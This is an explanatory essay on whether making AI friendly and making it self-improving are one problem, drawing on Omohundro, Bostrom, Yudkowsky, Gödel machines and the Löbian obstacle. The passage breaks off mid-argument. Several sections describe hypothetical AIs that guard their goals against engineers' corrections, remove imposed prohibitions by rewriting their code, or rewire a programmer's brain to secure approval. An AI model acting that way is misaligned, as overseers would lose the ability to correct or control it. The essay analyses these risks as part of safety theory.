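# Is making AI friendly the same problem as making it improve itself?

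## What would it mean for friendliness and self-improvement to be one problem?

Friendly AI is AI that benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so however capable it becomes. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds a better AI, and the improved system then does the same. Some writers hold that achieving the two is a single problem, or that nobody will solve one without the other. The idea goes back to the first Friendly AI designs of 2001. For years it concerned only hypothetical machines, but AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so it matters in practice whether making a system better and making it safe are the same job.

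The older term comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applied it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since these would fail once the AI improved. He defined Friendliness by outward behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human feelings of friendliness.

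Most of what Yudkowsky called friendliness is now called alignment, the match between what an AI pursues and what the people it answers to want. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing. An AI that faithfully serves a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster but unfriendly to everyone else. People also call a chatbot aligned today without any view on what a much stronger version would do, whereas Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness covers the stronger version too. Capability is separate from both and means how well a system can achieve goals, whatever the goals are.

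Self-improvement is recursive only if the system gets better at improving itself. Software can already change its own code in simpler ways that are easy to confuse with this. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) notes that a computer virus can rewrite its own code to hide from a scanner without getting better at anything. Other programs do improve by tuning themselves, but the easy gains soon run out. In his example, a program that optimises source code for speed is run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as recursive improvement, but buying more memory of the same type would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

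People have long disputed whether an AI would stall as that optimiser does. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yampolskiy also relays a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses mathematical induction. If a system AI₀ can build a slightly more capable AI₁, and AI₁ can do the same, then after enough steps some AIₙ is superintelligent. The induction also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. If the ability to design lags behind, the improvements shrink and eventually stop.

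A seed AI is an AI designed from the start to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. A successor is the next system, either a rewritten version of the same AI or a new one it helped build. Yampolskiy notes that after enough rewrites most of the original code may be gone, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests thinking of each step as an attempt to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

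Keeping the same goals from one generation to the next is the difficult part. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares the successor to a child that is then asked to create its own child. He adds that people may also ask each generation to refine the definition of "better". A distant descendant could then excel by a standard that nobody would have chosen at the start. This kind of gradual, unintended change is called goal drift, and its absence is called goal stability.

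### Why a system with goals would improve itself and guard those goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro ties self-improvement to goal stability, and much of the later discussion starts from his argument. He claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. The plainest account of his reasoning is *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper.

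Omohundro begins with a system that has a goal, which could be anything, and that takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Once it is powerful enough, such a system might change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps the system for the rest of its existence, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. Omohundro thinks efforts to forbid this will fail. If designers block access to the code, an intelligent system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it may build a second program to do the work instead.

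The lasting effects of self-modification also make it dangerous from the system's own point of view. A rewrite that subtly altered its goals would make every later action serve the wrong end, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concludes that the system will study itself closely before it changes anything, and that it will spell out its goals so that modifications made by future versions serve the goals it has now. He expects the result to be an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

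Why would the system protect that function? Suppose it ranks outcomes by a function U and is considering a switch to another function, V. After the switch it would take whichever action is best by V. Call that action a_V. Judged by U, a_V can at most tie with the action that is best by U:

max over a of E[U | a] ≥ E[U | a_V]

Here E[U | a] is the value of U that the system expects if it takes action a. The system decides whether to switch while it still has U, so it gains nothing by switching and usually loses. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. If someone tried to make it care about checkers as well, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess.

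The inequality assumes that the choice of utility function affects the world only through the actions that follow from it, which is not always true. A large utility function takes up storage, so the system might delete parts that it never expects to use. If rivals can inspect the function, a system could deter them by adding a preference for revenge, even when revenge would harm the system itself, and letting them see it. (Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.) A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Omohundro calls such situations rare and artificial, but they seem less rare if many AI systems are bargaining with each other and with people.

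In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepts the core of the argument but dislikes the word "drive". He observes that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also weakens the claim about self-improvement. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of more intelligence, and intelligence takes time and computing power. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove all its irrationalities, if this doesn't take too many resources, because an opponent could exploit them. Bostrom replies that an agent which doesn't expect to meet such an opponent has little to lose by leaving some of them in. He thinks the incentive to improve is very strong in the special case where the agent's goals have no natural stopping point and it could become the first superintelligence.

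All of this reasoning is about idealised agents, and it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system has goals and can foresee what a rewrite would do. Even then, it shows only that the system has a motive to keep its goals through a rewrite, and the system may not know how to do that.

### Ten rewrites, and still only paperclips

Omohundro's argument applies to any goal, including bad ones. Bostrom's related orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal as something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how hard each would be to build.

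Suppose an AI running a small factory always picks the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It writes version 1, which plans faster. Version 1 writes version 2, which learns faster. By version 5, none of the original code is left, and version 10 is far more capable than any human.

The original looked for cheap steel wire and version 10 is planning mines on other planets, but these are subgoals, which an intelligent agent revises all the time. The goal itself may also have needed translation, if the original recognised paperclips by their outline in a camera image and version 10 describes the world in terms of atoms. Suppose every one of these steps went perfectly, so that version 10's only goal is still paperclips.

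If Uₙ is the utility function of version n, goal stability means that Uₙ₊₁ = Uₙ at every rewrite, so that U₁₀ = U₀. This would be a technical achievement, because even if each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal would survive ten rewrites about 90% of the time and a hundred rewrites only about 37% of the time. But the equation only compares one version of the AI with the next and includes nothing about people, so solving goal stability in this story has not solved friendliness. Whether the AI is friendly depends on its goal content, which was set by U₀, and on what the AI does to people in pursuit of that goal.

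A more modest goal might not help much. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing by using more resources, it has no reason to stop.

Stability makes the paperclip AI worse, because the better it is at keeping its goals, the harder they are to correct. An engineer who notices the mistake at version 3 and tries to add some concern for human beings faces the same problem as the person teaching checkers to the chess robot.

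An AI could also fail in the opposite way, by starting with excellent goals and losing them by version 6. It would then not count as a Friendly AI, because the definition requires the system to stay friendly as it grows. So a Friendly AI that rewrites itself needs good goal content and either goal stability or a substitute for it, such as people who inspect and correct each successor. The two problems overlap here, and much of the case for calling them one problem depends on that overlap.

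### Four claims under one heading

People who say that friendliness and self-improvement are one problem may mean any of four things, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

1. Self-improvement requires goal stability. One version of this is about engineering: if goals drift, the process of improvement breaks down. A long chain of successors, each more capable than its parent and each with somewhat different goals, would refute it. The other version is about motive: a system that expects to lose its goals will decline to rewrite itself. A system that understood the risk and went ahead anyway, because the gain looked worth it, would refute that. The paperclip AI is no counterexample to either version, since its goals never moved.

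2. Enough intelligence produces good values. If so, friendliness comes free with capability. A single highly intelligent system with goals harmful to people, which it kept however much more intelligent it became, would refute the claim in its strict form. The looser claim, that intelligence merely tends to improve values, could survive a few such cases, and refuting it would take a comparison of many systems at different levels of capability. Good behaviour alone would not settle the matter in its favour. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits.

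3. One architecture must deliver both. This is a claim about design, that the machinery which lets an AI rewrite itself and the machinery which keeps it friendly have to be built as one thing. Yudkowsky's 2001 design leaned this way. The paperclip AI doesn't refute it, because someone could reply that the same architecture would have kept good goals just as faithfully. A line of successors that stayed friendly thanks to something outside the systems, for example people who test each one and discard the bad ones, would refute it.

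4. The same research, or the same AI researchers, will deliver both. This is a claim about labour, and it could be true even if the problems are quite distinct, much as one mechanic can repair both an engine and its brakes. Yudkowsky's own account supports it only in part. He thought that getting an AI to make correct decisions about Friendliness, and to learn more about it, resembled other problems in AI. Getting the AI to *want* to learn it was, in his view, a problem unique to Friendly AI. A long period in which capability rose while alignment failed to keep pace would count against the claim about research. As for AI researchers, the claim would fail if they sped up work on capability and turned out to be of little use for alignment, perhaps because success in alignment is harder to measure.

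The first two claims are also hard to reconcile. An AI might start out wanting paperclips and improve itself until it is very intelligent. If self-improvement requires stable goals, the AI still wants paperclips, so intelligence has not produced good values. If intelligence does produce good values, the AI must have lost its original goal, so self-improvement did not require stable goals. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain why an AI with bad goals would never become that intelligent.

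## How did the early Friendly AI literature connect the two?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI that already wants to be friendly will use whatever intelligence it gains to become better at being friendly. He did not claim that intelligence itself produces good values, although he had believed something close to that a few years earlier. Most of the design concerns how to give an AI this desire and make it last while the AI rewrites itself. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, intended to build a self-improving AI, so he had a practical reason to care.

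Yudkowsky divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition means making it able to learn friendliness, and structure means making it want to learn. For an AI that runs a city's traffic lights, content includes knowing that it should let an ambulance through. Acquisition lets it work out from a few such cases that lives matter more than journey times. Structure makes it treat an engineer's correction as useful information rather than interference.

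Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But nobody would have to solve it specially for friendliness, because an AI that couldn't learn in general would never become intelligent enough to need friendliness. Mistakes in content also matter less if the AI can learn. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the programmers would make some, and he wanted an AI that would find and fix them. He suggested that with a good enough structure, even someone who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might end up with the same AI as an expert would, though he saw several obvious ways this could go wrong.

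Friendliness depends heavily on capability in this scheme, but an AI can be capable without being friendly. It may be superb at learning and still not aim to find out what people value.

### Why imposed rules would not last

Yudkowsky argued that prohibitions written into code, like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, cannot make a seed AI safe, because a seed AI has full access to its own source code. If it concludes that some goal should count for less, it can edit the code to give that goal less weight. A feature will survive many rounds of rewriting only if it appears in the AI's description of itself and the AI has a reason to keep it. Otherwise some later version will delete it as dead code. Early on, the reason can be just "the programmers say so", but somebody eventually has to supply a better one.

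Yudkowsky gave the example of code that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore any evidence to the contrary. A young AI would simply believe it. Once the AI could think about its own beliefs, it would notice that no observation could change this one, and it would correct the fault. He expected the AI to treat an unexplained prohibition as the same kind of fault. The programmers could add a second rule to protect the prohibition, a third to protect the second, and then more rules to stop the AI from thinking about certain subjects at all. Every gain in the AI's intelligence would then be a threat to the programmers, who would have a motive to keep it stupid. Yudkowsky called this situation the "Adversarial Swamp".

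A fast sorting algorithm is different. If a programmer replaces it with a slower one, the AI will switch it back when it notices. If the programmer also deletes every memory of the fast version, the AI will eventually reinvent it, because fast sorting helps with almost anything it does. Yudkowsky concluded from this that any subgoal the AI could not produce for itself is unstable. Programmers may still add a feature before the AI can see the point of it, if the AI would eventually have arrived at it.

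He applied the rule to safeguards as well. Suppose a young AI that wants to be friendly has to judge another AI, which is new and untested. It would recommend precautions, and since it is also new and untested, it should recommend them for itself. A precaution may slow down a friendly AI a little and an unfriendly one a great deal. If *p* is the chance that the AI has gone wrong, *b* the benefit of the precaution in that case, and *c* its cost if the AI is fine, the AI should accept the precaution whenever

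p × b > (1 − p) × c

This assumes that the AI judges the matter as an outsider would, with no special attachment to its own power. Yudkowsky thought that humans evolved such an attachment and that an AI need not share it. He called the resulting agreement between programmer and AI "unity of will". The AI should then support safeguards such as a ban on hiding its thoughts from the programmers. They need an accurate picture of the AI to find its faults, so an AI that wanted to be friendly would undermine its own goal by misleading them.

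If all this works, each gain in intelligence makes the AI more reliably friendly, because it understands people better and gets better at spotting flaws in its own design. The mechanisms it uses to inspect and rewrite itself also keep it friendly. This is the closest the 2001 design comes to treating friendliness and self-improvement as one problem.

However, the same machinery would work just as well for an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky says that it makes no difference in the sorting example whether the AI is friendly. The paperclip AI would also restore its fast algorithm, and it would just as quickly remove any concern for people that an engineer had slipped in. Yudkowsky also accepted that, even in a friendly AI, an error in the judgements it uses to change its own goals could lead to catastrophe. More intelligence helps to correct most errors, but it may not correct this one, because the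 AI would be using the faulty judgements to decide what counts as a correction.

He also acknowledged that the argument so far was about subgoals. It doesn't explain where the AI's highest goals, which he called supergoals, should come from or how anyone could fix them.

### Goals that the AI treats as possibly mistaken

In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI with three supergoals that stops a programmer from removing one of them, because a future self that pursued only two would serve the AI's current goals less well. He listed this among the tendencies that designers must avoid, and proposed three layers of design to prevent it. Omohundro later used his chess robot to illustrate the same difficulty.

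**External reference semantics.** The AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, in the way that its beliefs about the sky are about the actual sky and may be wrong. What the programmers say then counts as evidence. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that some action is friendly. If the action is friendly, the AI expects the programmer to say so 80% of the time. If it isn't, the programmer will mistakenly approve it only 1% of the time. After the programmer approves, the AI's confidence is

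(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.86%

In the same example, a programmer's statement that the action is unfriendly would raise the probability that it is unfriendly from 10% to about 99.9%. Silence would slightly lower that probability, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

An AI like this has a reason to stay open to correction. Suppose it can't tell whether friendliness requires X or Y, and will choose correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers but only 50% of the time if it doesn't. Losing contact with them would make it worse at what it is trying to do. Goal stability also means something different here than it did for the paperclip AI. The AI's description of its goal may change many times while what it is trying to describe stays the same.

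Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to an AI's goals isn't enough. If the programmers' words define what is friendly, rather than just being evidence of it, the AI has a motive to control what they say. In one of his scenarios, an AI concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain to make him completely satisfied. Attaching probabilities works only if the AI understands that the programmers are trying to describe something that doesn't depend on their words.

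In **shaper/anchor semantics**, the AI eventually investigates where the programmers get their knowledge of friendliness. A shaper is anything that influences a person's moral conclusions, such as a belief that everyone's wishes count equally. By learning the shapers as well as the conclusions, the AI can handle cases that the programmers never mentioned. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic AI whose programmers have told it, separately for each of thousands of vehicles, to get that vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Vehicle 4,145 turns up just after a falling refrigerator has hit all the programmers, so the AI can't ask them what to do. None of the separate instructions covers this vehicle, but if the AI considers why the programmers gave them, it will infer that they meant vehicles in general and send this one off at 40 miles per hour too.

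The AI can also correct a programmer who combines a sound principle with a factual mistake. Yudkowsky describes a planet whose inhabitants quarrel about which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about which side produces fewer. An AI that has learned this shared goal can check the accident figures. An anchor covers the case where a programmer feels that something is wrong but can't fully explain why. If her explanation turns out to be bad, the AI keeps her verdict for the time being, assumes there may be a better reason, and looks for it.

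**Causal validity semantics**, the last layer, extends this attitude to the AI's entire design. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trying to type "friendly" sees "frq" on the screen. The *q* was not part of its plan, so the AI deletes it and continues, unless "frqendly" is somehow better. The AI should likewise regard itself as the product of its programmers' plan. A typing error in its code, a bit flipped by radiation and a badly conceived goal system can all make it differ from what they intended. If the programmers later decide that causal validity semantics was itself a mistake, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself without it.

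The design was meant to do more than stop an AI from turning on its makers. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he wanted a strategy that would produce the same good AI whoever the programmers were. The AI would start with its programmers' opinions, trace them back to emotions and habits of thought that nearly all humans share, and rebuild its morality from there. Six days later, in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he was tentatively ready to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to recognise any failure he could imagine as a mistake by a fallible programmer.

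The same message illustrates the claim with an imaginary conversation. A programmer tells an AI that if its programmers are ever horrified by what it is doing, it is probably wrong. The AI replies that in a real case its reasoning would still look correct to it and would override this rule. They eventually find a reason for the rule that the AI can accept. If it defers to programmers who are mistaken, it can probably put things right later, but if it overrides programmers who are correct, the damage may be permanent.

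By this stage the AI understands people and philosophy very well, and Yudkowsky added that a team having such a conversation would be far behind on its work. He had already recognised this timing problem in 2001. Moral philosophy is so difficult that a young AI's conclusions might be worthless, and the AI might begin very rapid self-improvement before they got better. He also wasn't sure that anything programmed into a sufficiently stupid system would survive its growth into a superintelligence. He therefore advised building each safeguard one stage early. External reference semantics, for example, had to be in place before the AI could resist changes to its goals. Friendliness improves as the AI becomes more intelligent, but much of it has to be in place beforehand, so a team has to know when the next stage is coming.

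Yudkowsky also conceded a more important difference between the two problems. Any competent AI will rewrite a deleted sorting algorithm, or recover any other ordinary technical skill, whatever its goals are. But if someone deleted *all* of an AI's friendliness, the AI would not recover it from a mere record of what the programmers had wanted, unless there is an objective morality that could persuade a mind with no goals at all. He didn't rule that out, but he didn't rely on it. An AI can repair parts of its friendliness because it can use the surviving parts to judge the damage.

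### Two early objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that Yudkowsky's theory of friendliness included things that belonged in a theory of intelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that Yudkowsky had modelled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the adjustment of probabilities in the light of evidence. Hibbard thought intelligence required this, but also sensory experience, reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and the ability to simulate the world. His example was causal validity semantics, which required the AI to model the process that led to its creation. He argued that any adequate intelligence would model the world, and that Yudkowsky had to count this as part of friendliness only because his theory of intelligence left it out.

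Hibbard was right about the modelling. But the paperclip AI could work out exactly how a programmer's mistake had left it wanting paperclips and still see no reason to want anything else. Yudkowsky had already made this point in 2001, writing that the fact that humans created an AI would not prove to an arbitrary intelligence that it should serve a human purpose. An AI needs intelligence to discover what its makers intended, and something more to care about it. Hibbard's objection therefore shrinks the part of the problem that is specific to friendliness but doesn't remove it.

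He also complained that the AI could not work out the full definition of friendliness until it was superintelligent, because the definition depends on what human minds have in common beneath their individual personalities. Until then, the programmers' chosen values would guide its learning, and Yudkowsky had set no rigorous standard for words such as "valid" and "mistaken". Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and to reflect the interests of the corporations and governments that owned them. He wanted regulation to prevent this. Yudkowsky had said in 2002 that a young AI could rely temporarily on the ethics of several particular programmers. That may be enough if the team sincerely wants its own identity not to matter, but an organisation that wants its own interests to prevail can leave out the part of the design meant to make its identity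 irrelevant.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose praise appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, raised a different doubt in a mailing-list message that Yudkowsky (2002) quotes and answers in *Re: supergoal stability*. Goertzel regarded a self-modifying goal system as a complex nonlinear system, like the weather. He thought the stability of such systems was very hard to predict from first principles, and that intuitions about it were usually wrong. People argued informally about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and even with that knowledge, nobody can predict a given weather system in detail. Goertzel suspected that the real study of goal stability would begin only when researchers had AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on.

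Yudkowsky replied that it was wrong to view a mind as only a nonlinear system, like the weather. Unlike the weather, which has no goals, a Friendly AI makes choices and tries to improve itself, and those choices work against random drift. He said that if people could look at the finished AI and see only a nonlinear system, its builders would have failed completely.

The reply explains why a well-built AI might be more stable than the weather, but it gives no way to check in advance that an AI is well built. The AI's choices keep its goals in place only if it can recognise harmful changes, and Goertzel doubted that it could do so reliably. His own proposal also has a drawback, since the experiments require people to build fairly capable self-modifying systems before they know whether those systems' goals will hold. In 2002 neither man had such a system to test, and they disagreed about whether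 the theory could be developed before one was built.

### Ten times less work, but no help from faster computers

Yudkowsky optimistically predicted that even an all-out attempt to build a superintelligence would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If so, a rival project would gain little speed by ignoring friendliness, and differences in funding or talent would matter more.

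The estimate refers to hours of work, and Yudkowsky allowed that friendliness might still require very deep understanding. The estimate also depends on the AI doing most of the moral learning itself. He had no comparable project to base the ratio on, and he presented it as a prediction of his theory.

He expected it to fail if computing power became extremely plentiful. Programmers could then replace careful design with directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variations of a program and keeps the ones that perform best. Building the AI would take them little time, so most of the remaining work would be on friendliness, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

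More computing power also affects the two problems differently before that point. It lets less brilliant researchers build an AI, because they can make up for poor understanding with brute force. It doesn't obviously make friendliness easier, since that requires a good architecture and an understanding of what the AI should value. In 2001 Yudkowsky believed that building an AI on the computers of the day would take more genius than making it friendly, but that as computers improved, building one would eventually take much less. He therefore thought waiting would make things worse. If friendliness and self-improvement were a single problem, better hardware should help with both, but he expected it to help with only one.

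### The separation in 2004

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes the division explicit. He says that Friendly AI requires someone to solve three problems:

1. Maintain a well-specified invariant in an AI that modifies its own goal system. The invariant is whatever about the AI's aim must stay the same while everything else changes.
2. Choose something good for the AI to do.
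3. Design the invariant so that it doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) described preserving an invariant through self-modification as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", a view that later formal work did not support. It ranked choosing something good for the AI to do as harder, and designing an invariant that wouldn't be lethal to humanity as hardest.

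Programmers can choose a good aim and still design a lethal invariant. For example, they might want the AI to please people and express this as a reward button that users press when they are satisfied. The AI might then fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. Similarly, an AI that learned to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the AI keeps its original goal, but that goal is not the one the programmers had in mind.

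A short list of moral rules would not be enough either. Yudkowsky pictures human values as a utility function with hundreds of components:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

If the programmers give the AI rough copies of U₁ to U₁₀, it will ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ when it acts, and may keep people safe from harm by restricting their liberty. He admits that human psychology doesn't run on a utility function, which makes the task even harder.

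He then sets Friendly AI against what he calls the easier problem of wiping out the human species, and lists four ways to solve that one:

- Researchers try out designs until they find a few things that work, and tack them together into an AI that improves itself. They need not understand why it works.
- They build a system that modifies itself by a partly random process, such as directed evolution, and keeps no fixed target.
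- They find a theory that lets the AI improve itself by deduction, with near certainty that each change preserves the invariant, but they don't understand enough to choose an invariant that does what they think it does.
- They rely on brute force, which becomes easier as computers get faster.

Directed evolution is on the list because Yudkowsky thought an AI could keep improving without keeping its goals. If he was right, self-improvement doesn't depend on goal stability, at least as a matter of engineering. The deductive route leads to something like the paperclip AI, whose goal is both stable and lethal. Nobody had built any of these systems, so the list is evidence of what Yudkowsky thought possible, not of whether any route would work. Still, it shows that by 2004 a leading advocate of Friendly AI thought people could achieve recursive self-improvement without friendliness, and more easily.

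His own proposal doesn't entirely separate the two problems, however. The programmers would give the AI a procedure for working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", rather than write down what is good themselves. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning from one missing fact to everything people might learn or come to regret, and it would act where their extended wishes agreed. If those wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

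The programmers do not have to get this procedure exactly right the first time. It only has to work well enough to work out from people's extended wishes what a better procedure would be, and then replace itself with that procedure. Yudkowsky compared this to building an AI just intelligent enough to improve its own code, and said that Friendly AI theory treats building such an AI "as a special case" of the same task.

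But an adequate procedure needs a workable account of what people want, and no amount of skill at improving code will supply one. The programmers also choose the starting point, and Yudkowsky did not know whether different reasonable starting points would all lead to the same result. He had found a method that the two problems share, but he had not shown that a solution to self-improvement would also solve friendliness.

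### Why friendliness could not wait

In a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky argued that researchers should not rely on developing powerful AI first and making it friendly afterwards, as they might hope to do if self-improvement is possible without friendliness. Friendly AI, as he conceived it, required an AI that could rewrite itself many times and preserve its target precisely. Most designs would not allow this, so researchers could not count on adding friendliness to an arbitrary design later.

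He pointed to two existing techniques. Neural networks gave good results, but people could not see how the networks reached their decisions. Evolutionary programming produced code that usually did what the programmers had asked in the situations they tested, but might also do something else. Researchers had spent years improving both techniques without asking whether they would suit Friendly AI.

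The argument makes friendliness a constraint on how people build a self-improving AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that the two are one problem. People would have to plan for friendliness from the start, but they could still build a self-improving AI without it. The argument also depends on Yudkowsky's view of what friendliness requires. If people could inspect and correct each successor, an AI might not need to preserve its own target so exactly, and a design that he considered unsuitable might be good enough. He compared the situation to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits and their successors had to pay for expensive repairs as the year 2000 approached. He feared that AI researchers would accumulate many powerful, well-tested techniques, and that building a Friendly AI would then mean redoing decades of their work from scratch.

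## Can a self-improving agent be sure its successor keeps its goals?

In 2004, Yudkowsky said that preserving an invariant through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory. A year earlier, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a design that seemed to support this claim, called the Gödel machine. This program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement by its current utility function. An agent that followed this rule should never adopt a successor with the wrong goals. But in 2013 Yudkowsky helped to show that the agent can't, in general, get the proofs it needs most, which are about successors that also act on proofs.

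### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One works on the machine's ordinary task, and the other, a proof searcher, looks for ways to improve the machine. The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the possible rewards, and the machine's utility function. The utility of a given situation is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

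The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

utility of running the rewrite at time t > utility of not running it and continuing to search

If the proof searcher completes a proof before time t, the machine runs the rewrite. The right-hand side of the statement covers every other rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine won't take a small gain now if waiting is worth more. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher as well as the task program. Both sides of the statement cover the rest of the machine's lifetime, so the proof already allows for any further rewrites the new software will make.

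Suppose the paperclip AI is a Gödel machine, and its reward each day is the number of paperclips it makes. A candidate rewrite doubles its planning speed but has a bug that makes it bend the wire into staples. The rewrite would lead to fewer paperclips, so if the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that switching would increase its reward, and it keeps its old code. It needs no separate mechanism to keep its goal stable.

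Schmidhuber proved that running any rewrite made under this rule is better than waiting for an alternative. He assumed that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. The axioms also need to be true, because consistent axioms can still imply falsehoods. Nobody has a complete list of true axioms about a real factory or the world outside it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the builders of today's self-improving systems have given up on such proofs and use statistical tests instead.

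One of the most useful rewrites would be a better proof searcher. The old machine can't list everything the new searcher will prove, because if it could, it wouldn't need the new searcher. It has to show that whatever the new searcher proves will be true, and better axioms would not remove this other difficulty.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its own logic

An agent that could predict every action of a smarter successor would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in more abstract terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper of that name, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A chess programmer reasons similarly when she is confident that her program will beat her without knowing which moves it will play.

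The wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes trust in a later agent as the ability to prove that whatever that agent concludes will be true. In a 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied when such trust is possible. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same kind as itself, which can then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

In their basic model, an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G. Let φ(b) stand for "action b achieves G", and let □φ stand for "there is a proof of φ in T". Suppose a parent agent is considering building a successor with the same goal and the same rule for acting.

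1. The successor will take action b only if it has proved φ(b) in T. The parent knows this from the successor's design. So whichever b the successor takes, the parent knows that □φ(b) holds.
2. The parent wants to conclude φ(b), that the action really achieves G. For this it needs the statement □φ(b) → φ(b), which means that if T contains a proof of φ(b), then φ(b) is true.
3. The parent can't predict which action the successor will take, so it needs this statement for every possible b. The parent also acts only on proofs, so it has to prove all these statements in T.

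The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what happens when a theory proves a statement of this form. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if φ is provable, it is true" only when it can already prove φ. So if the parent could prove the statement in step 3 for every b, T would prove that every action achieves G, and even melting down the factory's machines would count as a way to make paperclips. To trust T on all subjects, the parent would also have to prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

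The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "φ is false". T′ can then prove that T contains no proof of φ, since such a proof would make φ true. T has no proof of φ exactly when T′ is consistent, so T′ proves its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

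The obstacle applies only to general trust. If the parent can work out that the successor will do b, it may be able to prove φ(b) directly, but that requires a successor simple enough to predict. Both agents might also be entirely reliable even though the parent can't prove it.

The limits of real computers don't by themselves remove the problem. Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, whereas a real computer soon runs out of memory, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

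### Three rewrites, then no more

An agent can, however, trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be the original theory T. Let T₁ be T₀ plus a new axiom for every sentence φ: "if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new axioms are about T₀, not T₁ itself. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and T₃ about T₂.

Suppose the first version of the paperclip AI reasons in T₃.

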